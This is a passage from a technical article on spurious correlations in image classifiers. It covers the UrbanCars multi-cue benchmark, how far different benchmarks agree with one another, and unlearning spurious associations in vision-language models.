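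The method changes only the last layer, so it can also be used to test the 2018 claim. Kirichenko and colleagues took a standard ResNet-50 and retrained its last layer on ordinary and stylised photographs. The network kept the same filters but gave more weight to shape. The table compares the retrained network with networks trained from scratch on each set of photographs.

| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
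|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on photographs | 21.4% | 76.0% | 39.8% |
| Last layer retrained on both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 40.7% |
| Last layer retrained on stylised only | 34.0% | 65.1% | 36.7% |
| All layers trained on both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 45.7% |

Retraining the last layer on both kinds of picture produced most of the increase in shape bias but less than a sixth of the gain on ImageNet-C. Most of the robustness from stylised training therefore seems to come from changes in the filters rather than a greater reliance on shape. This agrees with Mummadi and colleagues' finding that stylisation works mainly as augmentation.

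### Two spurious cues at once

Waterbirds has one deliberate spurious cue, but photographs usually contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars to test whether existing methods can handle more than one cue. The task is to classify cars as city or country cars by their body type. The background and a second object beside the car also usually match the class. The training set has 4,000 pictures of each class, according to the paper's supplement, so its classes are balanced, unlike those in Waterbirds.

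Each picture consists of separate layers for background, object and car. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes how this lets researchers change one cue and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. They can remove the object without using an image-editing model to fill the hole, which avoids one of the doubts about edited photographs.

The second object agrees with the class in 95% of pictures. If the background does too, and the two vary independently, both cues disagree with the class in only about 20 of the 8,000 training pictures. With a third cue of the same kind, all three would disagree in about one. As cues are added, methods that balance the groups soon have too few examples in the smallest groups.

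*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) compares several methods of training ResNet-50 on UrbanCars. The second column of the table gives accuracy on pictures with the same mix of cues and classes as in training. The next three give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the named cues point to the wrong class.

| Method | Training mix | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong | Worst group |
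|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.5% | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 | 20.0% |
| EIIL | 98.0% | −7.2 | −10.1 | −55.9 | 25.1% |
| SPARE | 98.0% | −7.3 | −6.1 | −45.4 | 32.3% |
| Sebra | 91.9% | −3.8 | −14.8 | −23.2 | 60.3% |
| ShortcutProbe | 94.3% | −3.1 | −3.3 | −2.9 | 88.5% |
| Peel | 97.3% | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 | 94.1% |

With standard training, either cue alone cost about ten points or less, but the two together cost 61. The odds calculation used for the camel on grass explains why. Suppose that both cues are right 95% of the time and independent, and that the car's form makes the correct class \(L\) times more likely than the other. Then the odds in favour of the correct class are

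\[
\text{one cue wrong: } L \times 19 \times \tfrac{1}{19} = L, \qquad
\text{both wrong: } L \times \tfrac{1}{19} \times \tfrac{1}{19} = \frac{L}{361}.
\]

When only one cue is wrong, the other cancels it and the answer depends on the car, but when both are wrong, the evidence from the car must exceed 361 to 1 to outweigh them. An experiment that changes only the background can therefore greatly underestimate how much a network depends on the car's surroundings.

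### Suppressing one cue and strengthening another

On both UrbanCars and ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others.

Suppose someone labels the backgrounds in UrbanCars but not the second objects, and applies group DRO to the four combinations of car and background. A rule based only on the second object would be right about 95% of the time in all four groups, so its worst-group accuracy would be high and group DRO would not push the network to learn about the car. Finding out that the rule is always wrong when the second object doesn't match the car would require labels for that object.

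*Peel, Don't Whack* reports only one possible case of this in its comparison. Sebra more than halved the loss from a wrong background, but the loss from a wrong object grew from 10.1 to 14.8 points. The 14.8-point figure varied by about eight points over three runs, so the increase may be due to chance. SPARE reduced both losses. The effect is therefore a risk whose size depends on the method and on which cues people have labelled.

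For ImageNet, Li and colleagues used a watermark, text or a logo laid over a photograph. If such a mark appears more often in training photographs of one class than in the others, it predicts the class even though it has nothing to do with the object. *MiMu* (2025) examines watermarks together with backgrounds in vision transformers. Backgrounds were the stronger shortcut and led to the lowest accuracy on pictures where the cue no longer matched the class. With both cues present, accuracy was between the results for each cue alone, which the paper attributes to the network relying less on the background when it also had a watermark. If so, removing one cue may make the network rely more on the other.

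This differs from the UrbanCars result, where two wrong cues were far worse than one, but does not contradict it. The UrbanCars figures compare different pictures classified by the same network, while *MiMu* varies which shortcuts are available to learn.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* reports that Last Layer Ensemble, the method Li and colleagues proposed, reduces several shortcuts without strengthening others. The newer results in the table still depend heavily on what information each method has. EIIL, which tries to infer environments of the kind that IRM needs, gained only five points over standard training in the worst group, while SPARE gained 12. ShortcutProbe, which also used the class labels of validation pictures, reached 88.5% but lost four points on the training mix. Peel did best on almost every measure, but this version started from a handmade list, which presumably named the cues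 to look for. People making such a list for ordinary photographs could easily miss one.

Measuring reliance on the background directly gives the same ranking at the top. Swapping only the background changed 22.9% of the standard network's answers, 5.6% of ShortcutProbe's and 1.0% of Peel's.

### How far the benchmarks agree

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that benchmarks often disagree on which method is best, which makes it harder for practitioners to choose one. In published results for 22 methods, scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, another image benchmark, were negatively correlated. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

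Bell and colleagues set three requirements for a valid benchmark. Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others, since otherwise there is no problem to solve. Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies. The benchmark should also agree most with others that are difficult for the same reason.

For the last requirement, they needed to measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They trained one network in the standard way and another with more weight on small groups, and compared the probability each gave to the correct labels in the worst group:

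\[
K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{reweighted network})}{P(\text{correct labels} \mid \text{standard network})}
\]

Suppose the reweighted network gives the correct label for a picture of a waterbird on land a probability of 0.8, and the standard network gives it 0.3. Then \(K\) for that picture is \(\ln(0.8/0.3)\), or about 1. A value near zero means discouraging the use of the cue makes little difference. \(K\) depends on the network as well as the pictures, because a correlation is harmless if the network cannot detect the cue. Adding noise to the backgrounds in Waterbirds lowered \(K\), and adding noise to the birds raised it.

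The table gives results for seven image benchmarks. "Spread over groups" is the standard deviation of a standard network's accuracy across groups, in percentage points, and "spread over methods" is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods. A higher number in the last column means the benchmark agrees more with benchmarks with a similar \(K\).

| Benchmark | \(K\) | Spread over groups | Spread over methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
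|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |

ImageNetBG fails all three requirements. It uses the original photographs of ImageNet-9, and the standard network did about equally well on all its groups. This does not invalidate the experiments of Xiao and colleagues, which compared the same objects on different backgrounds. Animals vs. Plants fails only the last requirement, as does MultiNLI, a text benchmark. Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants as a check, using pictures from two continents that a network can hardly tell apart, so its failure is reassuring.

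The verdicts depend partly on judgement, because Bell and colleagues set no fixed threshold. A spread of 2.95 points across methods passes, while 2.16 fails. The last requirement is also based on comparisons among only about ten benchmarks. But \(K\) explains the most striking disagreement. NICO++ has a \(K\) of −0.47, so spurious correlations are not the main reason it is difficult, and a method that removes them can help only a little. Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to compute \(K\) for their own data and trust the benchmark with the most similar value.

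Waterbirds does well by these standards. Izmailov and colleagues had warned against it, but for a different use. The dataset can show whether a method stops a network from classifying by the background instead of the bird, but it is a poor test of whether the method taught the network to recognise birds.

### Unlearning in vision-language models

Large vision-language models are expensive to retrain, so researchers have begun to remove particular associations from models that are already trained. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* does this with a retain set of pictures on which the model should keep its answers and a forget set of pictures that expose the spurious link. The paper reports that, after unlearning, models less often described absent objects as present.

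The paper describes three ways of building these sets. One masks the background to make the retain pictures and masks the object to make the forget pictures. Another asks the model whether an object is present and sorts the examples by whether its answer was right. The third uses a language model to suggest cues that often appear with an object, and a detector to find them in photographs. It retains pictures that show the object without its cues and forgets those that show the cues without the object. These are rare combinations like a waterbird on land, but other models label them, and any cue the language model doesn't suggest stays unlabelled.

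Training then combines two aims:

\[
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}
\]

The simplest choice for the second term is \(\log p\), where \(p\) is the probability of the unwanted answer. Minimising it lowers \(p\), but \(\log p\) falls without limit as \(p\) approaches zero, so the model can keep gaining from changes that damage its other abilities. One alternative adds a penalty for drifting away from the original model on the retain set. Another, negative preference optimisation, replaces \(\log p\) with

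\[
\frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}\right),
\]

where \(p_0\) is the original model's probability for the same answer and \(\beta\) controls how sharply the penalty changes. This cannot fall below zero, so there is little left to gain once the unwanted answer has become much less likely than it was.

The paper reports fewer errors from spurious correlations on a range of tests, including Waterbirds, while general performance held steady or improved in most settings. As with last-layer retraining, the part of the model that turns pictures into features stays fixed. Training changes only the connection between these features and the language model, plus a small set of weights added inside the language model. Any improvement must therefore come from using the same visual features differently, and an object that those features do not capture will remain just as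 hard to recognise without its usual background.
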